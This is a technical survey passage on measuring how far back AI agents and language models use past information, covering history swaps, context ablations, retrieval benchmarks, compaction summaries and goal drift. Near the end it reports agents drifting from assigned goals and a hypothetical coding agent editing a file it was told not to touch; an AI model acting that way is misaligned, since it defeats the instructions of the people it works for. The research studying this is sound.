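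An experimenter can also remove information about the past from the agent's surroundings. Martin and colleagues prove that adding noise to the observations can always produce a copy of an environment in which no observation guarantees what came before. Comparing the original environment with this copy is necessary because a trace in the environment does not mean that an agent relies on it. In their experiments, agents needed less internal capacity with some visible paths but not with others.

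### What a good test requires

A history swap takes little computation in a simulator. The Put Back audit needed 384 policy decisions, from 64 pairs with two memories and three seeds each. Building two realistic histories that end in exactly the same present is harder, and requires control over the environment and access to the agent's memory. Some tasks have no such pairs, because different pasts always leave visible differences.

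The number of pairs limits what can be concluded from a uniform result. Both memories led to the same tray in all 24 Swap pairs, but even if they led to different trays in up to 12 percent of comparable cases, a sample of 24 would show no difference at least one time in twenty. Rarer effects need larger samples. If memory matters at 3 moments in 250, an experimenter would have to test about 250 random moments to have a 95 percent chance of including one. Constructing such moments takes far less testing but, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, does not reveal how often they occur.

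The outcome measure also has to record the direction of any change in the agent's behavior. This is easy when the agent chooses between trays, because each memory has a correct answer. When the agent writes software or holds a conversation, the experimenter has to specify in advance which actions would fit each past.

None of the audit's scores is a memory horizon, because Zhang and colleagues did not systematically vary the time between the event and the decision. An experimenter could measure the used horizon by testing the agent on two histories that differ only in the observation $k$ steps before the present, and repeating the test for $k = 1, 2, 4, \ldots, 128$. This would take 3,072 decisions with the same number of pairs and seeds as Put Back. The largest $k$ at which the action changes is a lower bound on the used horizon, and the largest $k$ at which it changes to the right choice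 shows how far back the agent can use its memory correctly.

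## How far back language-model agents read

In a language-model agent, software gives the model a task, runs the commands it writes, and adds the results to the context, the text the model reads before writing more. The model reads this text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Leading models of 2026 can read about a million tokens at once, enough for several long novels.

A language-model agent's context normally includes its own earlier output, so it can copy an answer it has already given without going back to the evidence, as the card-repeating agent did in Repeat First. But Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, note that some services delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns before the next turn begins. A conclusion in that reasoning then survives only if the agent also put it in a reply or a note.

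A language-model agent's lag can be measured in tokens or in turns, where a turn is one call to the model that ends in an action such as running a command. A turn may add 20 tokens or 20,000, so the lag in tokens is hard to estimate from the lag in turns. Most research on reading distance counts tokens and treats the prediction of the next token as the action.

### Prediction error with more and less context

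The oldest measure is a window ablation with prediction error in place of reward. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of $N$ tokens and a window of $K$, the average loss is

$$L_K = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{i-K}, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

which is the calculation that *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) describes for long-context models. Perplexity, the more familiar figure, is usually the exponential of this average. If $L_K$ stops falling at some $K$, older text does not help the model predict, on average.

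In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) applied this test to LSTM language models. Perplexity came within 1 percent of its full-context value with a window of 150 tokens on newspaper text and 250 on Wikipedia, which is why the distance is often given as about 200. It was about 10 tokens when the model had to predict determiners such as "the", 50 for frequent words and more than 200 for rare ones. Larger and smaller models had different perplexities but levelled off at about the same distance.

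Transformers extended the range, though by less than their context lengths suggested. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) studied the Routing Transformer, which could read 8,192 tokens, on books published before 1919. The model's perplexity stopped improving after about 2,000 tokens of context. A review of later work, *Beyond the Utterance* (Flynn and Ragni, 2026), puts the start of the plateau near 10,000 tokens for a larger model trained on internet text, and reports gains from up to 100,000 tokens for a model trained on computer code. The models and texts differ, so these figures show a trend but not a precise rate of progress.

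These figures are all averages, dominated by words that are predictable from nearby text. For the Routing Transformer, extending the context from 2,000 to 5,000 tokens lowered perplexity on rare tokens from about 1,200 to 1,180. Rare tokens made up 9 percent of the sample, so this improvement lowers the overall loss by only about 0.0015, or 0.05 points on a perplexity of 35. Predictions of tokens that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier kept improving as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. The effect on the average is even smaller for an agent. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and only one, a file name, depends on something it read long ago. If losing the old text raised the loss on that token by 10, the average loss would rise by 0.0001.

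A model can therefore have good perplexity on long texts without using them well. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024), Llama 2, which reads at most 4,096 tokens, had perplexity similar to that of three models with much longer contexts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites three studies that found no correlation between long-text perplexity and long-text comprehension. It also describes a modified metric, LongPPL, which computes perplexity only on the tokens that depend on distant context and correlates strongly with performance on long-context tasks.

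The curve of loss against context can also make a model appear to read further back than it does. When experimenters cut a text into segments, the tokens near the start of each segment have little context. If a model uses only the last 200 tokens, half of all tokens lack that much context in segments of 400 tokens, but only 5 percent do in segments of 4,000. Average loss therefore falls as the segments grow, although the model never reads further back than 200 tokens. Flynn and Ragni identified this problem in speech recognition and designed three evaluation methods that avoid it. With those methods, their models still benefited from up to 21.8 minutes of audio, with the largest benefit on recordings unlike the training data. On recordings similar to the training data, context beyond 20 to 82 seconds made no meaningful difference, so the same model design can appear to have a long or a short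 horizon depending on the test recordings.

Distant text looks more useful than it is to a language model that is unfamiliar with short windows. The same problem distorted the test of the blind navigators. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), even modest models trained on 8-token texts could beat the largest models trained on 1,024-token texts at predicting the first few tokens. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their test and treat their measured losses as upper bounds.

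The same problem affects comparisons between early and late positions in a text. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared an ordinary model with one that applies a block of its layers repeatedly. The looped model's loss fell more between about the 50th and the 500th token, but it started higher than the ordinary model's and was still higher at the end of the text. The larger drop therefore does not by itself show that the looped model used context better.

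### Shuffled and replaced text

Shuffling distant text tests whether a model uses its word order. Khandelwal and colleagues gave their LSTM 300 tokens of context and shuffled everything beyond a chosen distance. Shuffling beyond 50 tokens had no effect on the loss, but replacing the same stretch with random text from the training set raised it. The model was therefore still using the distant words as a rough indication of the topic, but not their order.

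Transformers gave similar results. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) reports that shuffling the first 256 tokens of a 512-token text barely changed predictions more than 50 tokens later. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) found that shuffling the words inside each sentence, or deleting everything except nouns, removed less than 15 percent of the usable information in mid- and long-range context. Sun and colleagues shuffled or replaced up to 6,000 tokens of distant text without notably affecting overall perplexity, though predictions of rare words got worse.

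These results are also averages, and the topic alone is often enough to predict an ordinary word. An agent needs more than the topic, because it has to distinguish "copy A over B" from "copy B over A", which contain the same words. Researchers can test for this by changing one meaningful detail and measuring the one prediction that should depend on it. Sun and colleagues did this with a novel in which the heading "Chapter IV" stood 2,300 tokens before "Chapter V". When they changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10, so the model gave it a probability at least 22,000 times lower. The used horizon at that position is therefore at least 2,300 tokens, even though the model's average loss shows no benefit from tokens that old.

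### Integration windows

An integration window is an influence profile measured over the words of a text. Neuroscientists had long measured such windows in the brain. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, brought the method to language models. They swapped one word in a 600-word text for another plausible word, kept the rest of the text fixed, and recorded how much the activity $a$ of each internal unit changed $\Delta$ words later. Averaged over many texts and swaps, the window is

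$$\theta(\Delta) = \text{average of } \left|a[k+\Delta] - a^{*}[k+\Delta]\right|,$$

where $k$ is the position of the swapped word and the star marks the altered text. Because the method swaps whole words, it can pick up a memory like the latch agent's, which gradients miss.

In every layer of GPT-2, the best fit to the window, scaled to 1 at distance 0, was a mixture of a power law and an exponential,

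$$\theta(\Delta) \approx c(\Delta+1)^{-a} + (1-c)e^{-b\Delta}.$$

The power-law share $c$ rose from 0.11 in the first layer to 0.27 in the eleventh, and the typical exponent $a$ fell from about 1.0 in the third layer to 0.51 in the last. Both changes lengthen the window. Skrill and Norman-Haignere found windows of the same shape in the larger model LLaMA. An untrained network weighted its whole input equally, so the decline with distance comes from training.

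When influence decays as a power law, the measured horizon depends heavily on the chosen cut-off. With $c = 0.25$ and $a = 0.51$, roughly the values for GPT-2's last layers, influence falls below 2 percent of its maximum after about 140 words and below 1 percent after about 540. For the leaky agent, whose memory fades exponentially, the same cut-offs give 37 and 43 steps. Some cut-off is still necessary, because different texts almost always lead a transformer to different internal states.

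Internal units may also change without any effect on what the model writes. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, therefore compared outputs. They kept the last $w$ words of a 100-word passage and deleted, shuffled or randomly replaced the rest. They then measured how far the predicted probabilities for the next word moved from the normal ones, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

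$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

where KL is the standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This is close to the Effective Remembrance of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, with a different measure of distance.

In both GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, the divergence fell as a power law as the window grew, and dropped sharply once the window included the start of the current sentence. Most of that drop came from punctuation, since it nearly disappeared when Liu and Ding deleted the last punctuation mark before the sentence. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which Skrill and Norman-Haignere removed all punctuation from their texts and still found that influence fell at sentence boundaries in the later layers. Perhaps those layers encode boundaries that have little effect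 on the output. The difference between the texts may also matter. The model may process a passage with one full stop missing as a single long sentence, whereas a text with no punctuation provides no basis for predicting a mark.

Both methods average over ordinary prose, in which few words matter for long. They describe a model's typical reading distance well, but swapping a heading such as "Chapter IV", which may matter much later, would hardly affect the curve because it is only one of thousands of swaps.

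### Attention weights

Attention weights are a poor measure of a transformer's used horizon, though they are easy to record. The Routing Transformer's attention heads (the parallel attention operations within each layer) attended to text more than 5,000 tokens back. But when Sun and colleagues compared the model with a version restricted to local attention, it was better by about the same margin at every context length, so most of its advantage came from modelling nearby text. Its long-range attention did help with the minority of words it could copy from far away.

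A large attention weight has little effect if the stored value is close to zero or if later layers ignore it. Attention sinks at the start of a text are the standard example.

Small or absent attention weights can also mislead. In the local version, each head could attend only to the previous 256 tokens, so a plot of any one layer's weights would have shown nothing beyond that. But each layer passes information to the next, so older information could travel about 5,000 tokens over the model's 22 layers.

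Attention is more useful for choosing what to test than as evidence of what matters. Kapl and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly they attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, a pattern that supports copying. Disabling the highest-ranked heads worsened both predictions late in the text and performance on tasks that the models had to learn from examples in the context.

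### Retrieval over a million tokens

In a retrieval test, the experimenter places a fact at a known distance before a question that asks for it, and fills the gap with other text. Repeating the test at different distances measures accuracy at each one. A correct answer is good evidence that the model can use text from that far back, if it could not have guessed the answer.

GraphWalks, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, is a related but harder test. The context describes a large network of randomly named nodes as a list of links from one node to another. In one kind of question, the model must list a node's "parents", meaning every node that links to it. In the other, it must do a breadth-first search and list all nodes exactly a given number of links away, which requires chaining several lookups. The score is F1, which combines the share of the listed nodes that are correct (precision, $P$)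 with the share of the correct nodes that the model listed (recall, $R$). In a June 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic published these scores.

| F1 score, percent | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1 million tokens | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Search, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
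| Search, 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

The parents question gives a rough bound on how far back a model reads. Since $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$ and precision cannot exceed 1, recall is at least $F_1/(2-F_1)$, which is 95 percent for Mythos 5 at a million tokens. If the links appear in random order, a model that could not read the oldest tenth of the text would miss about a tenth of the parents and score at most 94.7, so Mythos 5 must be reading nearly all of its context. Questions about nodes without parents loosen the bound a little, because a model could get them right however far back it reads. A model that found 41 percent of the parents and made no mistakes would match GPT-5.5's score of 58.5, but we can't tell from the score whether the parents GPT-5.5 missed were far away or scattered evenly.

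For simple lookups, Mythos 5 had nearly closed the gap between stated and usable context by June 2026, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had not. The million-token problems were slightly longer than the limit Anthropic set for its customers. On the search question, every model lost at least 11 points between the two lengths. Greater distance is only one possible reason, because the longer problems also contain larger networks to search. Padding one network with irrelevant text would separate the effects of distance and network size. The comparison between companies is also inexact, because Anthropic took GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI's announcement but scored its own models with a corrected rule for empty answers and a clearer version of the search question.

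Anthropic's later reports rely less on such tests. The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, contains only ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled form and its documentation. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6 percent of the hidden tests, against 86.3 percent for Fable 5 and 85.4 percent for Opus 5, and its runs used up to the full million-token context. This task is closer to real work than a list of random links, but it measures reading distance less directly because an agent that has forgotten part of the documentation can open it again. Running the same model with a limit of 200,000 tokens would show how much the rest of the context contributes.

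Retrieval questions also give the model a large hint, because they prompt it to look for information and specify what to find. A user might tell a coding agent early on never to change a certain configuration file. Half a million tokens later, the agent may correctly name the file when asked which one is off limits, but still edit it when fixing a bug seems to require it. Similarly, in experiments by Afendulev and colleagues, models left with only their attention cache could name the language they had been told to use, but hardly ever used it. A test of unprompted use would place the instruction at different distances from an ordinary task in which it matters, and compare the agent's behavior with its behavior in a run that contained the opposite instruction.

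### Summaries, notes and files

Many tasks need more than even a million tokens. The page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, released in November 2026, describes engineering work that runs for days. Agents can do such work with a shorter context by keeping what they need in other forms. The most common is compaction, in which the model writes a summary when the context reaches a set size, and the summary replaces the older text. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on BrowseComp, a set of hard web searches, with a budget of 10 million tokens and compaction at every 200,000, and the model found the answer in 88.0 percent of cases. On DRACO, a test of research reports, Anthropic left compaction out because it made no significant difference, which suggests that some long tasks need little information from much earlier in the work.

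Agents can also keep notes in files. Anthropic says Fable 5, its June model, stays focused over millions of tokens and improves its results using its own notes. This is the company's description of its own product, and it doesn't separate the effect of the notes from that of a better model.

Shao and colleagues built a set of simple tasks, ContextBench, to find out what summaries lose. They limited GPT-5.4 to a context of 32,000 tokens and fed it up to 24 times as much text. In one task the agent had to preserve certain details word for word, and in another it had to keep a Sudoku board up to date as moves came in. Agents that relied on summaries sometimes dropped or invented details. None of the existing methods they tried was perfect on all the tasks.

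Their alternative lets the model edit its own context as a file. In a standard agent, the context $c_t$ only grows, as new output joins the end:

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus f(c_t).$$

A self-editing agent can replace its context with any new one, $c_{t+1} = f(c_t)$. One agent kept a scoreboard of its helper agents, which it edited 163 times while its context stayed between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. Another compressed its history into a record of 86 scored attempts and a list of untried ideas. On software tasks lasting 12 hours, the self-editing agents scored 5 percent higher than agents with ordinary summaries and used 59 percent less computation.

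Text deleted from an agent's context can still influence the agent. Normally the system recomputes the stored keys and values for everything after an edit, but Shao and colleagues also tried keeping the old ones to save computation. If the agent deletes a paragraph, the old keys and values for the text after it still contain traces of that paragraph, and Shao and colleagues remark that this can even help. An experimenter who looked only at the visible text would miss this part of the agent's state.

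Summaries can also be vectors instead of words. In *Memo*, Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to find one object after another in the same house. After every 256 observations, the agent's transformer writes 32 summary vectors, and from then on the agent can use those observations only through the summaries. After 32,000 steps, about 4,000 vectors replace the entire history. The agent's success rate was 7.5 percent higher than that of a transformer that kept everything, with an eighth as many tokens. It also did much better than a transformer that could read all of the current search but none of the earlier ones. The summaries must therefore have carried useful information from earlier searches, well before the 256 observations the agent could read directly. Both the summarising agent and the one that kept everything improved for about 10,000 steps, two and a half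 times the length of their training runs, and then got worse.

### Measuring lag when the agent has copied a fact

Once an agent has copied a fact into a summary, its use of that fact has two lags to report. The source lag runs from the original observation to the action. The copy lag runs from the latest copy to the action, and it is the only one that context length limits.

Whether a compaction summary or a file counts towards the used horizon depends on where the experimenter draws the boundary of the agent. To measure the used horizon, the experimenter changes one observation and holds all later observations fixed. The agent carries a compaction summary from one step to the next, so the summary is part of the agent's state and should be allowed to change when the original observation changes. The relevant lag is then the source lag, which can be many times the context length. A file on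 a shared disk is better treated as part of the environment, like the wall-following agent's lane, because other people and programs can edit it. Reading the file again is then a new observation, which the experimenter holds fixed, so the influence of the original observation shows up only in the total effect.

For example, a coding agent with a context of 200,000 tokens might add about 1,000 tokens per turn while rewriting a company's billing software. On turn 5 it reads in a requirements file that invoices from before March 2019 must be rounded down. Its context fills up on turn 200, and it writes a summary of 4,000 tokens that includes the rule. That leaves room for 196 more turns, so it writes new summaries on turns 396 and 592. On turn 700 it writes the rounding function. The source lag, counted from turn 5, is 695 turns, or about 695,000 tokens. The copy lag, counted from the summary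 on turn 592, is 108 turns, or about 108,000 tokens.

If every summary preserved the rule and no other text mentions it, different interventions on the recorded run should give these results.

| Intervention | Code written on turn 700 |
|---|---|
| Change "down" to "up" in the text from turn 5, keep the summaries | Rounds down |
| Change "down" to "up" in the summary from turn 592 | Rounds up |
| Change the text from turn 5 and let the agent rewrite all three summaries | Rounds up |
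| Delete the rule from the summary from turn 592, leave the file on disk | Rounds down if the agent reopens the file |

The top row alone would suggest that the agent had forgotten the requirements file. If the summaries count as part of the agent, the third row gives a used horizon of at least 695 turns, which in tokens is more than three times the context length. The third experiment is laborious because there may be other copies of the rule. If the agent wrote a test on turn 650 that expects old invoices to round down, that test is also in the context, and the agent might follow it instead of the altered summary. The experimenter has to find and change every such copy, or let the agent redo all the turns in between, which may then go differently.

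The influence profile of such an agent has steps, because the rule remains available word for word within one context and either survives or disappears at each compaction. If a summary keeps a given detail nine times out of ten, independently each time, the detail has a 73 percent chance of surviving three compactions and a 12 percent chance of surviving twenty. The number of compactions matters more than the number of turns, so a larger context lengthens the used horizon even if the agent never looks at the older half of it. A summary can also mistakenly change "down" to "up". The code on turn 700 would then depend on a sentence from turn 592 that nothing the agent observed supports, and only a comparison with the requirements file would reveal the error.

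## Memory of the past and behaviour over long tasks

The coding agent in the billing example worked for 700 turns and used a rule it had read on turn 5. Its task length and memory span happen to be similar, but either could be long while the other is short. "Long horizon" can also refer to how far ahead an agent plans, how long its actions take to produce results, or how much weight its training gave to distant rewards, all of which can vary separately from memory.

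### Four other kinds of horizon

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it looks when choosing an action. A chess program may search 20 moves ahead while needing almost no memory, because the board shows nearly everything relevant. More generally, the theorem of Ni and colleagues shows that if the current observation contains everything that affects later observations and rewards, the agent needs only that observation, however distant the rewards. At the junction of the passive T-maze, by contrast, the agent has to remember a sign from the start of the corridor but only has to consider the next reward.

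Credit assignment length is how long an action takes to pay off. Let $G_n^\pi(h,a)$ be the reward expected over the next $n$ steps if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. Ni and colleagues define the credit assignment length after that history as

$$c(h;\pi) = \min\{\,n : G_n^\pi(h,a^*) > G_n^\pi(h,a') \text{ for every } a' \text{ that is not a best action}\,\},$$

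where $a^*$ is a best action, one with the highest expected total reward. This is the number of steps before the best action has earned more than any worse one. For a whole task, they take the longest such delay that an optimal policy meets, choosing the optimal policy for which it is shortest. Their estimates for existing tasks include every combination of long and short.

| Task (steps per episode) | History an optimal policy needs | Credit assignment length |
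|---|---|---|
| Passive T-maze (1,500) | whole episode | 1 |
| Repeat First (831) | 2 | 1 |
| Umbrella Length (100) | 1 | whole episode |
| Key-to-Door (530) | short | whole episode |
| Active T-maze (500) | whole episode | whole episode |

In the passive T-maze, the agent receives a small penalty immediately after any step that is not forward, and the reward for the final turn is also immediate. In Umbrella Length, the agent decides at the start whether to take an umbrella, but the consequence comes at the end.

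The discount factor $\gamma$ is a training setting that multiplies a reward $n$ steps away by $\gamma^n$ in the total that training maximizes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 percent of its value. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ could still learn the passive T-maze, since every best action there is also best for the immediate reward. The signal that trains the network to store the sign travels back through the network's own connections, and the discount does not affect this. By contrast, a chess program trained with $\gamma = 1$ gives full weight to distant rewards but has almost no memory.

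For language models, task length usually means the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

A system can complete a very long task with very little memory. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. A separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model, chose each move. Each call received a fixed strategy, the disks' current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The position of 20 disks on three pegs can be stored in about 32 bits.

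Error correction made this length possible. The system repeated each call until one answer was $k = 3$ votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability $p$ and all wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, a run of $s$ steps succeeds with probability

$$\left(1 + \left(\tfrac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

At an error rate of one per 1,000 calls, roughly what Meyerson and colleagues measured, voting gives the whole run a 99.9 percent chance of success. Without voting, the chance would be about $10^{-456}$. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the system only had to execute it.

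### The T-maze with a detour

In 2023, Ni and colleagues used two T-mazes to test whether transformers improve memory, credit assignment or both. In the passive version, the agent starts at the sign that shows which way to turn at the end. In the active version, it starts one step to the right and must step left to see the sign, and that step brings no reward until the final turn.

The transformer agents could use a cue from 1,500 steps earlier in the passive version, so memory doesn't explain why they failed the active version at 250 steps. The LSTM agents failed at that length too. Both kinds of agent reached the junction, so the walk down the corridor doesn't explain the failure either. Transformers beat LSTMs at delays of around 100 steps. Adding layers helped at that length but not at longer ones. Results were similar in Key-to-Door, where the agent has to fetch a key long before it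 reaches the door.

The active maze does not completely isolate credit assignment. An agent gains nothing from stepping left until it can use the sign, and it can learn to use the sign only from episodes in which it happened to step left. The maze may therefore be hard partly because the agent must learn to step left and to use the sign at the same time.

The 1,500-step record also depended on very simple observations. In another task, the agent saw a colour in an image, collected apples, and then had to choose the door of that colour. At delays beyond 120 steps, the transformers' success rate was close to one third, about what a policy without memory achieves. However, they collected more apples than the LSTMs, and apples made up most of the reward when delays were long.

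Later studies have varied memory and discount within one agent, and run agents far beyond the length of their training.

### Exploration with a discount of zero

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, asked when an agent rewarded only for its score during training will still explore, meaning try actions in order to learn from them. They fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to estimate the value of each action from the latest tokens of its history. In one task, the agent repeatedly chooses among three slot machines whose odds stay fixed for 30 rounds on average. In the other, Frozen Lake, it repeatedly crosses a small grid with holes, and the layout stays fixed for 30 crossings on average. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a player who knows the answer in advance gets 1.

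| Memory (tokens) | Slot machines | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 256 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 32 | −0.05 | not tested |

With enough memory, the agent beat Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, which scored 0.61 on the slot machines. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff for each machine from a probability distribution based on the results so far, then plays the machine with the highest draw. With too little memory, the agent did no better than random play. Frozen Lake needs a longer memory window because each crossing takes more tokens. On the slot machines, a memory of 256 tokens beat one of 1,024 by slightly more than the sampling error.

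Rentschler and Roberts then set the discount between rounds to 0, so training did not reward an action for revealing information useful in later rounds. Performance on the slot machines hardly changed, although they had expected exploration to disappear. On Frozen Lake, where rewards later in the same crossing still counted, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.41, still far above random play.

To explain this, Rentschler and Roberts propose that the model's value estimates vary with irrelevant details of its history. This would make its choices nearly random while it has little evidence, much like Thompson sampling. Their evidence comes from many trials on the same machines with different random histories in the context. The agents' early choices differed between trials, and their later choices became more consistent. Rentschler and Roberts say they have not established this mechanism theoretically.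 If it is right, replacing old, useless observations would change the agent's action, so its used horizon would look long even though the agent was using those observations only as a source of randomness.

A simpler mechanism may contribute. If each machine's chance of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an untried machine should pay half the time on average, and one that has failed on its only try should pay a third of the time. An agent that always picks the machine with the higher estimate will therefore switch to an untried machine if its first try fails. The agent gains information by switching, even though it considers only the expected payout.

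### Alike at 500 steps, far apart at 4,000

The memory in these experiments was a window of recent tokens. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang and colleagues propose an agent that uses a design called Recurrent Summary Memory. The agent has a 32-step buffer and a four-vector summary. When the buffer is full and another step arrives, the network computes a new summary from the old summary and the buffer, then empties the buffer. It learns what to keep from rewards alone.

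Wang and colleagues compared this agent with a GRU, a transformer that keeps its full history, and an adaptation of Memo, which adds new summary vectors without discarding the old ones. They trained every design three times for 8 million steps, on tasks of at most 500 steps, and then let the frozen agents run for 4,000 steps. In their version of Key-to-Door, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a door, with the layout unchanged. In MazeRunner, it must reach three goals in a maze with unfamiliar controls.

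The table gives the number of doors or goals per 500 steps. For the last column, Wang and colleagues wiped the agent's memory at the start of every attempt.

| | Key-to-Door, first 500 | Key-to-Door, last 500 | MazeRunner, first 500 | MazeRunner, last 500 | MazeRunner, last 500, wiped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Summary Memory | 29.1 | 46.0 | 25.0 | 26.6 | 22.2 |
| Same, but adding to the old summary | 29.8 | 45.2 | 20.8 | 5.0 | 21.2 |
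| GRU | 29.6 | 40.6 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 15.7 |
| Full-history transformer | 27.4 | 28.2 | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Memo | 29.6 | 10.6 | 19.5 | 1.8 | 22.2 |
| Trained without carrying a summary | 2.0 | 2.9 | 18.4 | 19.2 | 18.2 |

In the first 500 steps of Key-to-Door, the five agents with memory score nearly the same. By the end, their scores range from 10.6 to 46.0. A good agent should improve after the first 500 steps because it no longer has to search for the key. The full-history transformer's final score of 28.2 is roughly equal to its starting score, so it is a poor result.

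The agent in the second row differs from the first only in adding each new summary to the old one instead of replacing it. The two performed about equally well at the training length, and also at 4,000 steps on Key-to-Door. On MazeRunner, however, the performance of the agent that adds summaries collapsed. Its summaries had drifted steadily in one direction and grown to tens of times the size of the other agent's. Wiping its memory at each attempt prevented the collapse, so the cause was the memory it carried over from earlier attempts.

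Memo also recovered when its memory was wiped, but the full-history transformer did not, so retained history alone cannot explain the transformer's decline. Both agents faced longer contexts than in training. MazeRunner training also contained only single attempts, so repeated attempts were new to every agent. These results are a reason not to assume that a growing memory will keep working beyond its training length, but it might still work if trained on longer tasks.

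Old information can also hinder an agent. When the Key-to-Door layout changed every 500 steps, the agent with the fixed summary completed an average of 9.4 doors per later layout, while no other agent averaged more than 1.9. But it found any door in only 34 percent of those layouts, compared with 72 percent for the agent trained without a carried summary, which could not remember the way back. The agent with the fixed summary may have searched the wrong places because it remembered an earlier layout.

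Three interventions show that the agent's decisions depend on its summary:

- Clearing the summary whenever the buffer emptied removed its benefit on all four tasks. On two of them, the agent then did worse than one trained without a carried summary, so some of the loss came from putting it in an unfamiliar condition.
- Blocking attention to the summary, while leaving it in place, reduced Key-to-Door performance to the level of the agent trained without one. Weaker blocking caused smaller losses.
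- Transplanting the summary from a different room made the agent much more likely to visit that other room's key location first. In a card-counting task, the agent gave the other game's counts until it next rewrote its summary.

The transplant is a history swap that replaces only the summary. It is the strongest evidence of the three because the agent's errors matched the content of the transplanted summary.

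A single summary vector worked as well as four, eight or sixteen on Key-to-Door. This is less surprising given how little information the task requires, since the positions of a key and a door among 64 cells amount to 12 bits. The result doesn't show whether a small fixed summary would be enough for an agent running a business.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

A language-model agent may go wrong late in a task because it has lost information it needed, or because it fails to act on information still in its context. Studies of goal drift, the tendency to depart from an assigned goal over time, give the clearest examples of the second kind of failure.

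Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the context, set the goal of low emissions but told the agent to pursue profit first. The agent then had to notice when to return to the emissions goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from that goal after a profit phase of 16 steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64 steps and 90,000 tokens.

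The original goal stayed in the context throughout, so the drift could not have come from the goal falling outside the window. Most drift scores fell sharply when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length, so distance was not the main problem either. When they replaced the agent's own past replies and tool use with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

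In March 2026, Menon and colleagues found that newer models resisted the original pressures much better. Their drift score is the share of the budget invested in the wrong stocks, with uninvested money counted at half weight. Every model they tested except GPT-4o mini scored practically zero over 30 steps. They then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

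In a related test, most models invested new money correctly but did not sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Unclear instructions may explain some failures of this kind, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

Menon and colleagues also reversed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, leaving the rest of the history unchanged. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing the old goal. The record of earlier trades served as a copy of that goal, like the summaries in the billing example. Someone who tested these agents by changing only the system prompt would wrongly conclude that they could not read that far back.

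### Running a simulated business

Business simulations last longer, and in most of them the agent loses access to old text. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a vending machine over about 25 million tokens. They could see only the latest 30,000 tokens but had tools for keeping notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one person who tried the task, but every model had runs that went badly wrong.

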